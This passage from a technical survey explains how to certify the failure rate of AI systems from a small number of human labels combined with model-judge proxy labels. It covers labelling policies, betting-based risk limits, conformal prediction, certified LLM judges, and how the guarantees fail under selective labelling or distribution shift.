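2. Under any policy, $\mathrm{Var}(Z)$ is smallest when $G$ is the expected loss given the output, $\mu(X)$. This was also the best proxy for a random sample.
3. With that proxy, the only part of the variance that depends on the policy is $E[\sigma^2(X)/\pi(X)]$, where $\sigma(X)$ is the standard deviation of the loss given the output.
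4. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,
$$\big(E[\sigma]\big)^2=\Big(E\Big[\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}\sqrt\pi\Big]\Big)^2\le E\Big[\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi}\Big]E[\pi] .$$
Since $E[\pi]=B$, the term in step 3 is at least $(E[\sigma])^2/B$. It reaches this minimum when $\pi$ is proportional to $\sigma$:
$$\pi^*(X)=B\,\frac{\sigma(X)}{E[\sigma(X)]} .$$

The formula applies as long as it gives no probability above 1. If the proxy is not the exact expected loss, the root-mean-square of $L-G$ given the output replaces $\sigma$. Zrnic and Candès had derived the same rule for large-sample confidence intervals in *Active Statistical Inference* (2024).

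For a pass/fail loss with failure probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It is largest at $p=0.5$ but falls slowly, so an output with a 1% chance of failure should still get a fifth of the labelling probability of one with a 50% chance. Under the best policy, humans therefore still check many outputs that look safe.

In the running example, the proxy is wrong on 14% of flagged answers and 2% of passed ones, so the best policy checks flagged answers about 2.6 times as often. The table shows how the effective number of labels changes with the way the operator divides 300 human labels.

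| Flagged answers checked | Passed answers checked | Effective number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| 21 (random sample) | 279 | 730 |
| 49 (best policy) | 251 | 820 |
| 150 | 150 | 570 |
| 250 | 50 | 200 |

The random sample does slightly better here than the earlier 720 because the proxy's average now includes the human-labelled answers. The best policy gains only about 13%. Dividing the labels equally is worse than sampling at random, and concentrating them on flagged answers is worse than having no proxy. Two thirds of the proxy's errors are misses, which people can find only among the passed answers.

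Selective labelling gains more when the judge can tell which of its verdicts are doubtful. Take the earlier variant that marks 5% of answers as doubtful, 30% of which are failures, and use the failure probabilities as $G$:

| Proxy's verdict | Share of answers | Failure probability | Standard deviation of loss | Best labelling probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7% | 86% | 0.35 | 3.1% |
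| Doubtful | 5% | 30% | 0.46 | 4.0% |
| Passed | 88% | 0.6% | 0.08 | 0.7% |

With a random sample, the effective number of labels was about 900. With these labelling probabilities, it would be about 1,650.

### The minimum labelling probability

Much of this gain can disappear when the operator needs a finite-sample guarantee. If the proxy misses a failure on an output that had labelling probability $\pi$, the weighted loss can be as large as $1/\pi$. To keep the capital from going negative, the stake must satisfy

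$$\nu\le\frac{1}{1/\pi_{\min}-\alpha} ,$$

where $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest probability that the policy gives to any output. For $\alpha=0.10$, the cap is 1.11 if people label everything, 0.20 if $\pi_{\min}$ is 0.2 and 0.01 if it is 0.01.

The gambler must set the stake before seeing the output, so a very low probability of checking even one output limits every bet. Suppose there are no failures, the proxy flags nothing and $\delta=0.10$. If people check each output with probability 0.2, the capital reaches ten after 114 outputs, or about 23 labels. If the average probability is still 0.2 but it drops to 0.01 for some outputs, reaching ten takes about 2,300 outputs and 460 labels.

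Even below the cap, large weights make large bets dangerous. The next table gives the number of human labels needed for the average log capital to reach $\log 10$ in the running example, if the gambler uses the best constant stake. Where there is a proxy, people check about 1% of the answers.

| Labelling method | Human labels needed |
|---|---|
| Label everything, no proxy | 970 |
| Random sample, original proxy | 440 |
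| Random sample, proxy that can mark doubt | 340 |
| Best policy by variance, same proxy | 320 |
| Halfway between the last two policies | 280 |

Measured by variance, the best policy nearly doubled the effective number of labels, but here it needs only 6% fewer labels than random sampling. A single miss among the passed answers gets a weight of about 150 and wipes out about three quarters of the gambler's capital. Moving the probabilities halfway back towards random sampling reduces the largest weights, and the method then needs fewer labels despite its higher variance.

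### Tests of the labelling policies

Xu and colleagues tested four policies with a risk limit of 0.1, a failure probability of 0.05 and, for the three selective ones, a budget of 30% of the examples:

- label everything;
- label a random 30%;
- use a pretrained model's probabilities to compute the expected loss and its standard deviation, and label in proportion to the latter;
- start from the same probabilities, but adjust both quantities with regressions that learn from each new label.

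In the simulation, each example had a score drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, which was also its true probability of being positive. The system classified an example as positive if its score was above the threshold, and false positives counted as failures. The risk at threshold $\lambda$ is then $(1-\lambda)^2/2$, so the lowest safe threshold is $1-\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.553$. Each of the 100 trials ended after 2,500 labels.

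The two policies based on the model's probabilities came closer to this threshold than the other two at every number of labels. With all four, fewer than 5% of trials ever had an unsafe threshold. The paper shows the label savings only as curves, but the variance formula gives a rough best case. At the optimal threshold, and ignoring the minimum labelling probability, the best policy would need a little under 40% as many labels as labelling everything. The test is favourable because the proxy gives the exact failure probabilities and more than half of the examples have scores too low to be false positives.

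The other test, like the one by Einbinder and colleagues, calibrated sets of possible labels for ImageNet photographs. It used the same classifiers as Bates and colleagues and up to 3,000 labels per trial. The two probability-based policies again did best, with almost identical results, so learning from the new labels added little to the classifier's own probabilities. The violation rate also stayed below 5%.

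### When random labelling is as good or better

These policies depend on knowing where the proxy is likely to be wrong. In *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) estimated a presidential candidate's approval rate from survey data. Their predictor was trained on a small dataset, and its uncertainty scores were poor. Preferentially labelling the people it was least certain about gave a smaller effective sample and much more variable results than random labelling, because a few people with large prediction errors had very low probabilities of being labelled.

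Li and colleagues propose mixing random and uncertainty-based labelling. The operator estimates the proxy's squared error for each output and chooses the mixture with the lowest estimated variance. To allow for mistakes in those error estimates, the method minimizes the worst variance over a range of possible mistakes. The researchers prove that, in large samples, the best mixture is no worse than either policy alone, provided the operator can estimate it consistently. In the survey experiment, the mixture did better than both.

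Sfyraki and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Active Sequential Prediction-Powered Mean Estimation*, cast more doubt on uncertainty-based labelling. They reran the survey experiment from *Active Statistical Inference*, which had weighted uncertainty-based and random labelling equally, and found that purely random labelling produced slightly narrower intervals. On two other real datasets and a synthetic one, its intervals were comparable to the equal mixture's and often narrower.

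They also derived a finite-sample bound for the weighted estimate that holds throughout the stream. When they used an online-learning rule to choose labelling probabilities that reduce this bound, the probability settled at the maximum the budget allowed. But the rule didn't use the current output, so a policy with reliable information about which outputs are doubtful could still do better.

### Prediction-powered e-values

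Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, extend the weighting to many other statistical tests. An e-value is a nonnegative measure of evidence whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. Many e-values are products of one factor $e_i(Y_i)$ per example, where $Y_i$ is the human label. If $\hat Y_i$ is the proxy's guess of that label, the method replaces the factor by

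$$e_i(\hat Y_i)+\frac{S_i}{\pi_i}\big(e_i(Y_i)-e_i(\hat Y_i)\big) .$$

The new factor has the same expected value as the original. If the original factors are between $a$ and $b$, with $a$ above 0, the new ones can't be negative as long as every labelling probability is at least $1-a/b$. A betting test at the maximum stake has $a=0$, so this condition would require a label for every example. To avoid that, the gambler has to bet less.

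For risk control, the factor is a linear function of the loss, and the formula reduces to the one Xu and colleagues use. Both methods also place the same condition on the minimum labelling probability and the cap on the stake. Csillag and colleagues' method is more general. Any procedure that is valid for every set of valid e-values remains valid with the new ones, and if the analyst could stop at any time with the original e-values, the same is true with the new ones.

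They tested the method on four problems:

- To estimate how common diabetes is from short survey answers, it used labels for about 1% of people. Its interval was narrower than one from the labels alone and one from the original prediction-powered method, which had to set some labels aside for training. Treating the predictions as true gave an interval that missed the correct value.
- With about 0.5% of labels, it tested whether the error rate of a classifier for forest types had risen above an acceptable level. It detected the increase much earlier than a test on the labelled examples alone.
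- On the same forest data, it found the point at which the error rate changed, while the method without predictions found no change.
- With a 10% labelling budget, it recovered more than half of the links in a simulated causal network, as many as an analysis of all the data. The analysis of labelled data alone found none.

The paper describes the savings as often 100-fold to 1,000-fold, but these figures compare the labelling budget with labelling everything. They don't show that the proxy replaces 99% or more of the labels needed for a given precision. In the causal network, which provides the clearest comparison with full labelling, the saving was tenfold. A follow-up, *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026), studies how to choose labels for risk monitoring under a fixed budget.

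### Betting directly on predictions

The approach in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* doesn't weight or correct individual losses. In each round, the analyst fits a model to a small labelled batch and uses it to predict the labels of an unlabelled batch. A score $K_0$ summarizes these predictions and is higher when more of them are positive. The analyst then repeats the whole calculation on $m$ datasets drawn from the situation that the hypothesis describes, which gives scores $K_1,\dots,K_m$. The e-value for the round is

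$$\frac{(m+1)K_0}{K_0+K_1+\dots+K_m} .$$

If the hypothesis is true, all $m+1$ datasets come from the same source and the e-value averages 1, however bad the predictions are. The test multiplies the e-values across rounds, so the analyst can stop at any time.

However, this shows only that the data as a whole differ from the hypothesis. Conclusions about the labels require a further assumption. For a failure rate, the relation between the true labels and the proxy's inputs must stay fixed. A judge must therefore have the same error rates on the new system as on the old one, which may not hold if the systems make different kinds of mistakes. If the analyst has to estimate the comparison distribution, the test's false-alarm rate can also rise by as much as the total variation distance between the estimated and true distributions.

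One experiment tested whether a version of Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate at mathematics than a version of Llama 3.1 8B, with Qwen2.5 14B as the judge. Each round used 10 human labels and either 10 or 60 judge labels, for up to 800 rounds. Adding the new e-values to existing tests increased their power, but the gain was smaller with 60 judge labels than with 10. The paper reports power after a given number of rounds, not how many labels the method saved. For risk control, an operator would need comparison data from a system whose failure rate is exactly $\alpha$, and is unlikely to have such a system.

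### Prediction-powered active testing

Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, work with a fixed pool of $M$ outputs instead of a stream. People label $n$ of them, and the method picks each one from those still unlabelled. If $q_k$ is the probability with which it picked the $k$-th output, that output gets the weight

$$V_k=1+\frac{M-n}{M-k}\left(\frac{1}{(M-k+1)q_k}-1\right) .$$

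If every remaining output was equally likely, $q_k=1/(M-k+1)$ and the weight is 1. The estimate of the pool's risk is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}V_k\big(L_k-w(G_k-\bar G)\big) ,$$

where $w$ is the proxy weight and $\bar G$ is the average proxy loss over the pool. This is unbiased for any fixed $w$.

The estimate averages the term $L-w(G-\bar G)$, so the best way to choose the next output to label is with probability proportional to the term's absolute value. The true loss is unknown, so a second model predicts the label, and the method uses the root-mean-square of the term under those predictions. It also mixes in some random selection so that no probability is too low. When the experimenters chose outputs this way but left out the weights $V_k$, the risk estimates were biased.

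The method gives confidence intervals for the risk on the pool, but they are valid only in large samples and don't directly apply to future outputs. It therefore can't certify a risk limit in the sense that the betting methods do.

Ashouritaklimi and colleagues compared it with other methods over 1,000 trials with 500 labels each. The table shows the median squared error of the risk estimate, in millionths, for a regression on metabolic pathways and a classifier of CIFAR-10 photographs.

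| Method | Metabolic pathways | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no proxy | 410 | 1,300 |
| Active testing, no proxy | 14 | 2,500 |
| Method of *Active Statistical Inference* | 45 | 98 |
| Prediction-powered active testing, full weight | 4 | 170 |
| Prediction-powered active testing, weight one half | 11 | 100 |

Squared error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, so the best results correspond to about 100 times fewer labels than random sampling without a proxy on the metabolic data, and about 13 times fewer on CIFAR-10. Part of the gain comes from the proxy alone. In a separate comparison, random sampling with the proxy beat both methods without one, though active selection reduced the error further. On CIFAR-10, active testing without the proxy was worse than random sampling, and its 90% intervals contained the true risk only 68% of the time, compared with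 89–90% for the new method.

These tests used squared error and cross-entropy, which have no upper limit, so a few outputs can account for much of the total loss. That probably explains the size of the savings on the metabolic data. A pass/fail loss counts every failure equally, so there is less to gain from finding the worst ones.

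## Other guarantees: average coverage, label quality and agreement with people

A few human labels and many model-predicted labels can also support three other guarantees. These resemble the high-confidence risk limit, but each one guarantees something different, and its probability refers to a different source of randomness.

| Guarantee | What is random | What it promises |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limit | The calibration set | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss on future cases is at most $\alpha$ |
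| Average coverage | The calibration set and one future case | The set of possible labels omits the correct one with probability at most $\alpha$ |
| Label quality | Only the choice of items that experts check | With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average error in this particular dataset is at most $\alpha$ |
| Agreement with people | The calibration set | With probability at least $1-\delta$, people disagree with at most a share $\alpha$ of the verdicts that the judge gives |

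### Average coverage

Conformal prediction is for systems that return a set of possible labels, like the photograph classifier in the experiment by Einbinder and colleagues. A score $S(X,Y)$ measures how badly a label $Y$ fits an input $X$, and the set contains every label whose score is at or below a threshold. The operator computes the scores of the correct labels in the calibration set and uses the $k$-th smallest as the threshold, where $k=\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$.

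The proof assumes that the calibration examples and the future case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The future case's score is then equally likely to have any of the $n+1$ possible ranks, so it is at or below the threshold with probability $k/(n+1)$, which is at least $1-\alpha$.

That probability is an average over calibration sets. With $n=300$ and $\alpha=0.10$, the threshold is the 271st smallest score and the average coverage is 90.03%. But an operator has only one calibration set, and the resulting failure rate exceeds 10% about 47% of the time and 12% about one time in eight. A high-confidence limit with $\delta=0.10$ would use the 278th smallest score, giving larger prediction sets.

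Coverage varies even more with fewer labels. Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* that with ten labels and a 90% target, coverage has an 11% chance of being below 80%. They try to stabilize the threshold by adding scores from unlabelled examples.

### Why guessed scores break the ranking argument

Scoring unlabelled photographs as if the classifier's top guess were correct tends to give scores that are too low, because the top guess normally has the lowest score of any label. The future case's true score is then more likely to rank high than low, so the proof fails.

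For example, when guesses vastly outnumber human labels, the threshold is roughly the 90th percentile of the top guesses' scores. For about 10% of photographs, even the top guess scores above the threshold, so the set is empty. Coverage can then reach 90% only if every other set contains the correct label.

Zhou and colleagues express the loss as a bias term. If $F_S$ and $F_{\tilde S}$ are the distribution functions of the true and guessed scores, and $\hat q$ is the threshold from the pooled scores, coverage is at least

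$$1-\alpha+\frac{N}{N+n}\big(F_S(\hat q)-F_{\tilde S}(\hat q)\big) .$$

For example, suppose 91% of the guessed scores but only 84% of the true scores are below the threshold. With 20 human labels and 4,000 guesses, the bound is then about 83% instead of 90%.

### The nearest-neighbour correction

Adding the average error to every guessed score would fix their mean, as the correction term does for a risk, but a threshold depends on the upper end of the distribution. Zhou and colleagues therefore correct each score separately. For an unlabelled photograph $\tilde X_i$ with top guess $\hat Y_i$, they find the human-labelled photograph $X_j$ whose top guess has the closest score, and borrow its error:

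$$\tilde S_i=S(\tilde X_i,\hat Y_i)+S(X_j,Y_j)-S(X_j,\hat Y_j) .$$

Suppose the top guess for an unlabelled photograph scores 0.30, and the top guess for the closest human-labelled photograph scores 0.31. If the labelled photograph's top guess was right, the borrowed error is zero and the unlabelled photograph's score remains 0.30. If it was wrong and the correct label scored 0.85, the borrowed error is 0.85 − 0.31 = 0.54 and the corrected score is 0.30 + 0.54 = 0.84.

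The method then pools the corrected scores with the human-labelled ones and applies the usual rule for the threshold. All the examples must be independent draws from one distribution, which is stronger than exchangeability. The corrected scores approach the right distribution only if the score densities are also smooth and the borrowed true score depends on the unlabelled photograph only through the neighbour's guessed score. Even then, convergence requires more human labels, and the error bound contains constants that the operator doesn't know.

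Under the theorem, the coverage gap also shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, down to the bias term. The proof treats the pooled scores as independent, but with 20 human labels, all 4,000 corrected scores use errors from the same 20 photographs. Adding unlabelled photographs can't remove the chance error in those 20. The method is therefore better understood as a way to make coverage more stable than as a guarantee of 90% coverage.

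It often succeeds. On CIFAR-10, a collection of photographs in ten categories, adding 4,000 unlabelled photographs to 20 human labels reduced the average distance from the target coverage by 77%. But the benefit depended heavily on the score. The table shows this distance in percentage points with 80 human labels. The simple score is one minus the classifier's probability for the label. The cumulative score adds that probability to the probabilities of all the labels the classifier ranks higher.

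| Dataset and score | Human labels alone | With corrected guesses | If all labels were known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, simple | 2.6 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| CIFAR-10, cumulative | 2.6 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet, simple | 2.7 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, cumulative | 2.7 | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With 20 human labels and the cumulative score on ImageNet, the corrected guesses produced sets averaging 161 labels, compared with 166 when all labels were known. The smaller sets suggest that coverage was slightly too low. The supplement to *Semi-Supervised Conformal Prediction With Unlabeled Nonconformity Score* also reports that the method did no better than human labels alone, and sometimes worse, when the top guesses were inaccurate enough.

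Some methods calibrate without human labels for the target data, but they need other information about the model's errors. *Conformal prediction without knowledge of labeled calibration data* (2025) assumes a known limit on how much the scores of the model's guess and the correct label usually differ. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (2026) relaxes the threshold to allow for wrong guesses, which improved coverage in its experiment but made the prediction sets larger. The size of the adjustment depended on the classifier's loss on the new data, which the experiment assumed was known.

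### Synthetic data with a floor on coverage

A different approach is to limit how much bad guesses can move the threshold. Bashari, Lotan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic-Powered Predictive Inference*, calibrate with a small set of real labelled examples and a large synthetic set, such as pictures from an image generator. Their method maps real scores onto synthetic ones, but they show that it reduces to a simple rule. The operator computes a threshold $\tilde q$ from the synthetic scores and then restricts it to lie between two of the ranked real scores:

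$$\hat q=\max\big\{\min\{\tilde q,\,S_{(b)}\},\,S_{(a)}\big\} .$$

Here $S_{(a)}$ is the $a$-th smallest real score. The ranks $a$ and $b$ depend only on the sample sizes, the target coverage and a setting $\beta$ that controls how far the synthetic data can move the threshold. Since $\hat q$ is never below $S_{(a)}$, coverage is at least $a/(n+1)$ by the ranking argument for the real scores, however bad the synthetic data are.

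With 15 real labels and a 95% target, ordinary conformal prediction has to return every possible label, because its threshold would be the 16th-smallest score and only 15 exist. With $\beta=0.4$ and plenty of synthetic data, the new rule uses the larger of the synthetic threshold and the highest real score. The real labels alone then guarantee coverage of at least 15/16, or 93.75%, and good synthetic data can raise coverage to the target. Reducing $\beta$ to 0.2 gives the synthetic data more influence but lowers the guaranteed minimum to 87.5%.

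The floor holds even if the synthetic data depend on the real calibration set, so the operator can select synthetic examples that resemble the real ones without splitting the labels. The operator could also use proxy-labelled outputs as the synthetic set. Bashari and colleagues stress that simply mixing real and synthetic scores would not give these bounds.

*General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) extends the idea to other losses and lets the operator set the target and the worst case directly. The procedure aims for the target when real and synthetic data match; otherwise the worst case applies. In an experiment on predicted protein structures, the target error rate was 5% and the worst case was 10%. Both methods still control an average over calibration sets, so neither provides the high-confidence limit.

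*How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) keeps model-predicted labels out of the final calibration. It uses them, corrected with some human labels, to learn how uncertainty varies between inputs. It then sets the final threshold using only a separate set of human labels, so the usual average guarantee holds. On eight regression benchmarks, this made coverage more even across different kinds of inputs and the prediction sets smaller.

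### Limiting the errors in a finished dataset

Sometimes the labels themselves are the product, for instance when a team needs a labelled dataset for research. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, use a model for the easy items and experts for the rest. They treat the $M$ items and their correct labels as fixed, so the guarantee involves no assumption about where the data came from. If $Y_i$ is the expert's label, $\bar Y_i$ the label in the finished dataset and $\ell$ the error measure, the guarantee is

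$$P\left(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(Y_i,\bar Y_i)\le\alpha\right)\ge1-\delta .$$

The model supplies a guess $\hat Y_i$ and an uncertainty score $U_i$ for each item. The procedure then looks for the highest uncertainty at which it can still keep the model's guesses:

1. Draw a random sample of items and have experts label some or all of them, weighting the results if the labelling probabilities are unequal.
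2. For each possible cut-off $u$, compute an upper confidence bound on
$$E(u)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(Y_i,\hat Y_i)\,\mathbf 1\{U_i\le u\} ,$$
the error that would remain if the dataset kept every guess with uncertainty up to $u$.
3. Find the lowest cut-off whose bound exceeds $\alpha$.
4. Send every item at or above this cut-off to experts, and keep the model's guesses for the others.

Raising the cut-off can only add errors, so $E(u)$ never falls. The procedure can therefore leave too many errors only if it goes past the first cut-off at which $E(u)$ exceeds $\alpha$. This happens with probability at most $\delta$, as in fixed-order testing, and each bound only needs to be valid on its own.

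Candès and colleagues tested the procedure with $\alpha=\delta=0.05$ and the betting bound of Waudby-Smith and Ramdas. GPT-4o labelled the texts and a standard image classifier labelled the photographs. The last column gives the error from a simpler rule that sends every item with an uncertainty of at least 10% to an expert.

| Task | Error with model labels only | Expert labels saved | Error with fixed 10% cut-off |
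|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of news articles | 38% | 14% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 25% | 28% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 19% | 18% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet photographs | 22% | 60% | 3.2% |

The fixed cut-off exceeded the 5% limit on two of the four tasks, while the new procedure met it on all of them. The savings in expert labels depend on whether the uncertainty scores identify the model's mistakes. On misinformation, GPT-4o made fewer errors than the image classifier but saved far fewer labels.

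Combining two models saved far more expert labels than using either alone. For the news articles, GPT-4o saved 14% of expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 8%, but a trained router that assigned each article to one of the two models and re-estimated the uncertainty saved about 42%. Training the router requires a small, fully labelled sample. Routing each item to the more accurate model isn't necessarily best, because a model that is always right but always has high uncertainty scores would save no expert labels.

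The procedure also works for numerical errors, but the tests of this used the normal approximation. In 1,000 trials on protein structures with a limit of 0.36, the 95th percentile of the error was 0.367, so the error exceeded the limit slightly more often than permitted.

The limit applies to the whole dataset, including the expert labels, so the error rate among the model's labels can be much higher. If the model labels 14% of the items, a 5% limit allows more than a third of its labels to be wrong. Someone who later analyses only the model-labelled items can't rely on the 5% figure.

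Limiting errors in individual labels also takes far more human work than estimating an average. In the running example, the proxy is wrong on 3% of the 30,000 answers, and the operator might want at most 1% of the labels to be wrong. Checking all the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but leave the misses, which are 2% of all answers and are scattered among the passed ones. Without a better uncertainty score, experts would also have to check half of the passed answers, for a total of about 16,000. The corrected risk estimate used 300 human labels because it needs only the average error, not the location of each mistake.

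### Agreement on the verdicts a judge gives

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) applies risk control to the judge itself. The judge compares two answers and gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least $\lambda$. The method guarantees, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that among the verdicts given, the rate of disagreement with the majority human preference is at most $\alpha$. It uses the exact binomial bound and fixed-order testing.

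This approach needs a good measure of confidence to avoid withholding most verdicts. Jung and colleagues found that the judge's own probabilities overstated its agreement with people. They instead simulated several human annotators by prompting the judge separately with example preferences from each, then averaged the resulting probabilities. Confidence is then low when the simulated annotators disagree. For GPT-4 on one benchmark, this reduced the average gap between confidence and agreement from 0.22 to 0.10.

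In a cascade, cheap judges decide the easy comparisons and pass the rest to stronger judges. A cascade of three judges was tested on summaries with 500 human-labelled comparisons, $\delta=0.10$ and a target of 90% agreement with people. It gave verdicts on 56% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random splits. GPT-4, using the lowest threshold at which the observed disagreement was below the limit, met the target in only 47.5% of splits. In a test on chatbot replies with a target of 85%, the cascade gave verdicts on 63% of cases and met the target in 91% of splits. GPT-4 agreed with people on only 78% of these comparisons when it judged all of them.

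*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* lets a judge of factual answers search the web and try again when it is uncertain. The judge abstains only if it is still uncertain after the search. With a limit of 20% wrong verdicts, the search raised the share of answers that one small judge could assess from 7% to 82% on a benchmark of real search questions. But in 14–29% of cases, the search made the judge less certain.

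The proof applies to one pair of confidence thresholds chosen in advance, but the main procedure searches all pairs for the one that accepts the most verdicts. The paper also reports a version that divides $\delta$ among the pairs. With 1,000 calibration examples there can be a million pairs, and dividing $\delta=0.05$ among them would raise the minimum number of accepted calibration examples from 14 to 76 for a 20% limit. Average error rates over 100 splits were at or below the limit in every configuration, but an average can meet the limit while many individual splits exceed it. The verdicts treated as correct in the main tests came from another model with access to reference answers, so these tests don't directly measure agreement with people.

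When a judge has to choose among many answers, its probability is spread over all of them and its confidence becomes less informative. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, address this in two stages. Conformal prediction first produces a shortlist that contains the human favourite with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The judge then picks from the shortlist or abstains, with a separate limit $\varepsilon$ on its error rate when the favourite is on the list. If both limits are 10%, the intended agreement on accepted cases is

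$$(1-\varepsilon)(1-\alpha)=0.9\times0.9=0.81 .$$

This result needs an extra assumption, that the shortlist omits the favourite less often when the judge is more confident. Suppose the shortlist omits it in 10% of all cases, but all of these omissions occur in the half of cases that the judge accepts. The omission rate among accepted cases is then 20%, and the bound on agreement falls to $0.9\times0.8=0.72$. The assumption held approximately in the paper's tests.

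With ten candidate summaries and Qwen2.5-72B as the judge, the two-stage method accepted 64% of cases and met the 81% target in 96% of random splits. A one-stage version with the same confidence measure accepted 50% and met the target in 73% of splits. Li and colleagues attribute the one-stage failures to disagreement that doesn't fall steadily as confidence rises. But fixed-order testing remains valid even then, and should only stop earlier and accept fewer cases. Chance variation in the test sets could explain part of the shortfall, but not why average agreement was below the target for some judges, so the one-stage version may not have followed the exact procedure.

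### A certified judge does not certify the system

Even a valid guarantee of agreement doesn't limit the failure rate of the system that the judge evaluates. Suppose a system may fail on at most 10% of its answers. The judge gives pass/fail verdicts on 80% of the answers and abstains on the rest, and people agree with at least 95% of its verdicts, as certified. The judge flags only 4% of the answers it assesses, so the system looks safe. The true rates are these:

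| | Share of answers | Flagged by the judge | True failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge gives a verdict | 80% | 4% | 9% |
| Judge abstains | 20% | No verdict | 30% |
| All answers | 100% | | 13.2% |

Every flag is correct, but the judge also passes failures that make up 5% of the answers it assesses. It therefore agrees with people on exactly 95% of them, so the certificate is valid even though the system exceeds its limit. The certificate allows for the missed failures, since the failure rate among assessed answers is at most the flag rate plus the disagreement rate, or 9%. It does not cover the answers on which the judge abstains.

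Those answers may well differ from the rest. Jung and colleagues collected several human opinions on each chatbot comparison. On average, 90% of annotators agreed with the majority where the judge gave a verdict, but only 82% did where it abstained.

The operator could release only answers that the judge passes. In this example, the failure rate among released answers would be $0.05/0.96$, or about 5.2%, and the judge's certificate would be enough to bound it if the flag rate is known. But the system would withhold 23% of its answers.

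To certify the system as it is, the operator needs human labels for the answers the judge abstains on. If the judge's calibration set is a random sample of all the system's answers, it already contains some of these labels. The operator can then use the whole sample to bound the system's failure rate, with or without the judge's verdicts as proxy labels, but this bound needs its own share of $\delta$ for both certificates to hold simultaneously.

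## Assumptions behind the guarantee and how they fail

Every certificate of a system's risk depends on four conditions: sampling is random, future cases come from the same source as the calibration cases, one fixed proxy labels both samples, and the human labels are correct. Some violations make a certificate false, while others only make it harder to obtain.

### People skip the hard cases

Even a random draw of outputs can produce a biased sample if people skip the ones that are hard to judge. At the unsafe threshold in the running example, 11% of answers are failures, and the proxy misses failures on 3% of answers and raises false alarms on 1%. Suppose the missed failures take the longest to check, and people skip half of the ones drawn. The correction term then averages 0.005 instead of 0.02, and the corrected estimate averages 0.095, which is below the limit of 0.10. An estimate from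 human labels alone would average 0.096. With 300 labels and the normal approximation, the unsafe threshold would pass about 23% of the time instead of 2%, and with 3,000 labels it would pass almost 60% of the time.

Song and colleagues created a similar problem in their house-price data by making expensive houses two, five or ten times as likely to be labelled. Every method gave biased results, including an ordinary regression on the labelled houses, and stronger selection generally caused more bias. If selection depends on something the operator has recorded, such as the length of an answer, the operator can detect it by comparing the labelled and unlabelled samples and can correct it by weighting. Selection on the true loss is much harder to detect, because nobody knows the losses of the unlabelled outputs.

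A safe remedy is to count every skipped answer as a failure. In the example, this restores the estimate to 0.11. If people also skip some good answers, the estimate will be too high. The guarantee still holds in that case, but the method loses power.

### Users, prompts or the system change

A certificate describes the mix of cases in the calibration data. Suppose the questions in the running example are of two kinds, and hard ones become more common after calibration:

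| | Easy questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Share during calibration | 80% | 20% |
| Share afterwards | 60% | 40% |
| Failure rate | 5% | 20% |
| Proxy's flag rate | 5% | 15% |

The risk rises from 0.08 to 0.11, although the system is no worse on either kind of question. The operator could collect new proxy labels, which would average 0.09, but adding the old correction of 0.01 would give an estimate of 0.10, still below the true risk of 0.11.

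Reweighting makes the old human labels count in proportion to the new mix. Each calibration example gets the weight $w(x)$, the ratio of its probability in the new data to its probability in the old. Here the weights are $0.6/0.8=0.75$ for easy questions and $0.4/0.2=2$ for hard ones. If the chance of failure for a given input is unchanged, the new risk is

$$R_{\text{new}}=E_{\text{old}}[w(X)L]=E_{\text{new}}[G]+E_{\text{old}}[w(X)(L-G)] .$$

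The second form uses new proxy labels, so only the correction term needs weights. The proxy's average error is zero on easy questions and 0.05 on hard ones. The weighted correction is therefore $0.4\times0.05=0.02$, and the estimate is $0.09+0.02=0.11$.

Weighting loses some precision even when the weights are exactly right. In this example, 300 weighted human labels give about as much precision as 240 unweighted ones. Hultberg and colleagues give a high-confidence bound for weighted losses whose margin depends on the sum of the squared weights. Cutting off large weights reduces the variability but generally introduces bias (*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses*, 2026).

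### What reweighting has to know

Reweighting fails if the system gets worse on a given kind of question. If the system now failed on 30% of hard questions, the true risk would be 0.15, but the weighted human labels would still give an estimate of 0.11. Reweighting also fails for cases missing from the old data, such as questions in a new language, because there are no examples to reweight.

Another difficulty is that the weights may be unknown. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves a weighted guarantee for known weights and suggests estimating unknown ones with a classifier that tells old cases from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both and assigns a case probability $c$ of being new, the weight is $c/(1-c)$. A hard question in the example has $c=2/3$, so its weight is 2. The paper doesn't prove a guarantee for estimated weights, and *Weighted Bayesian Conformal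 Prediction* (2026) still lists that problem as open. It also points out that the weighted guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets, so it doesn't provide the confidence level $1-\delta$.

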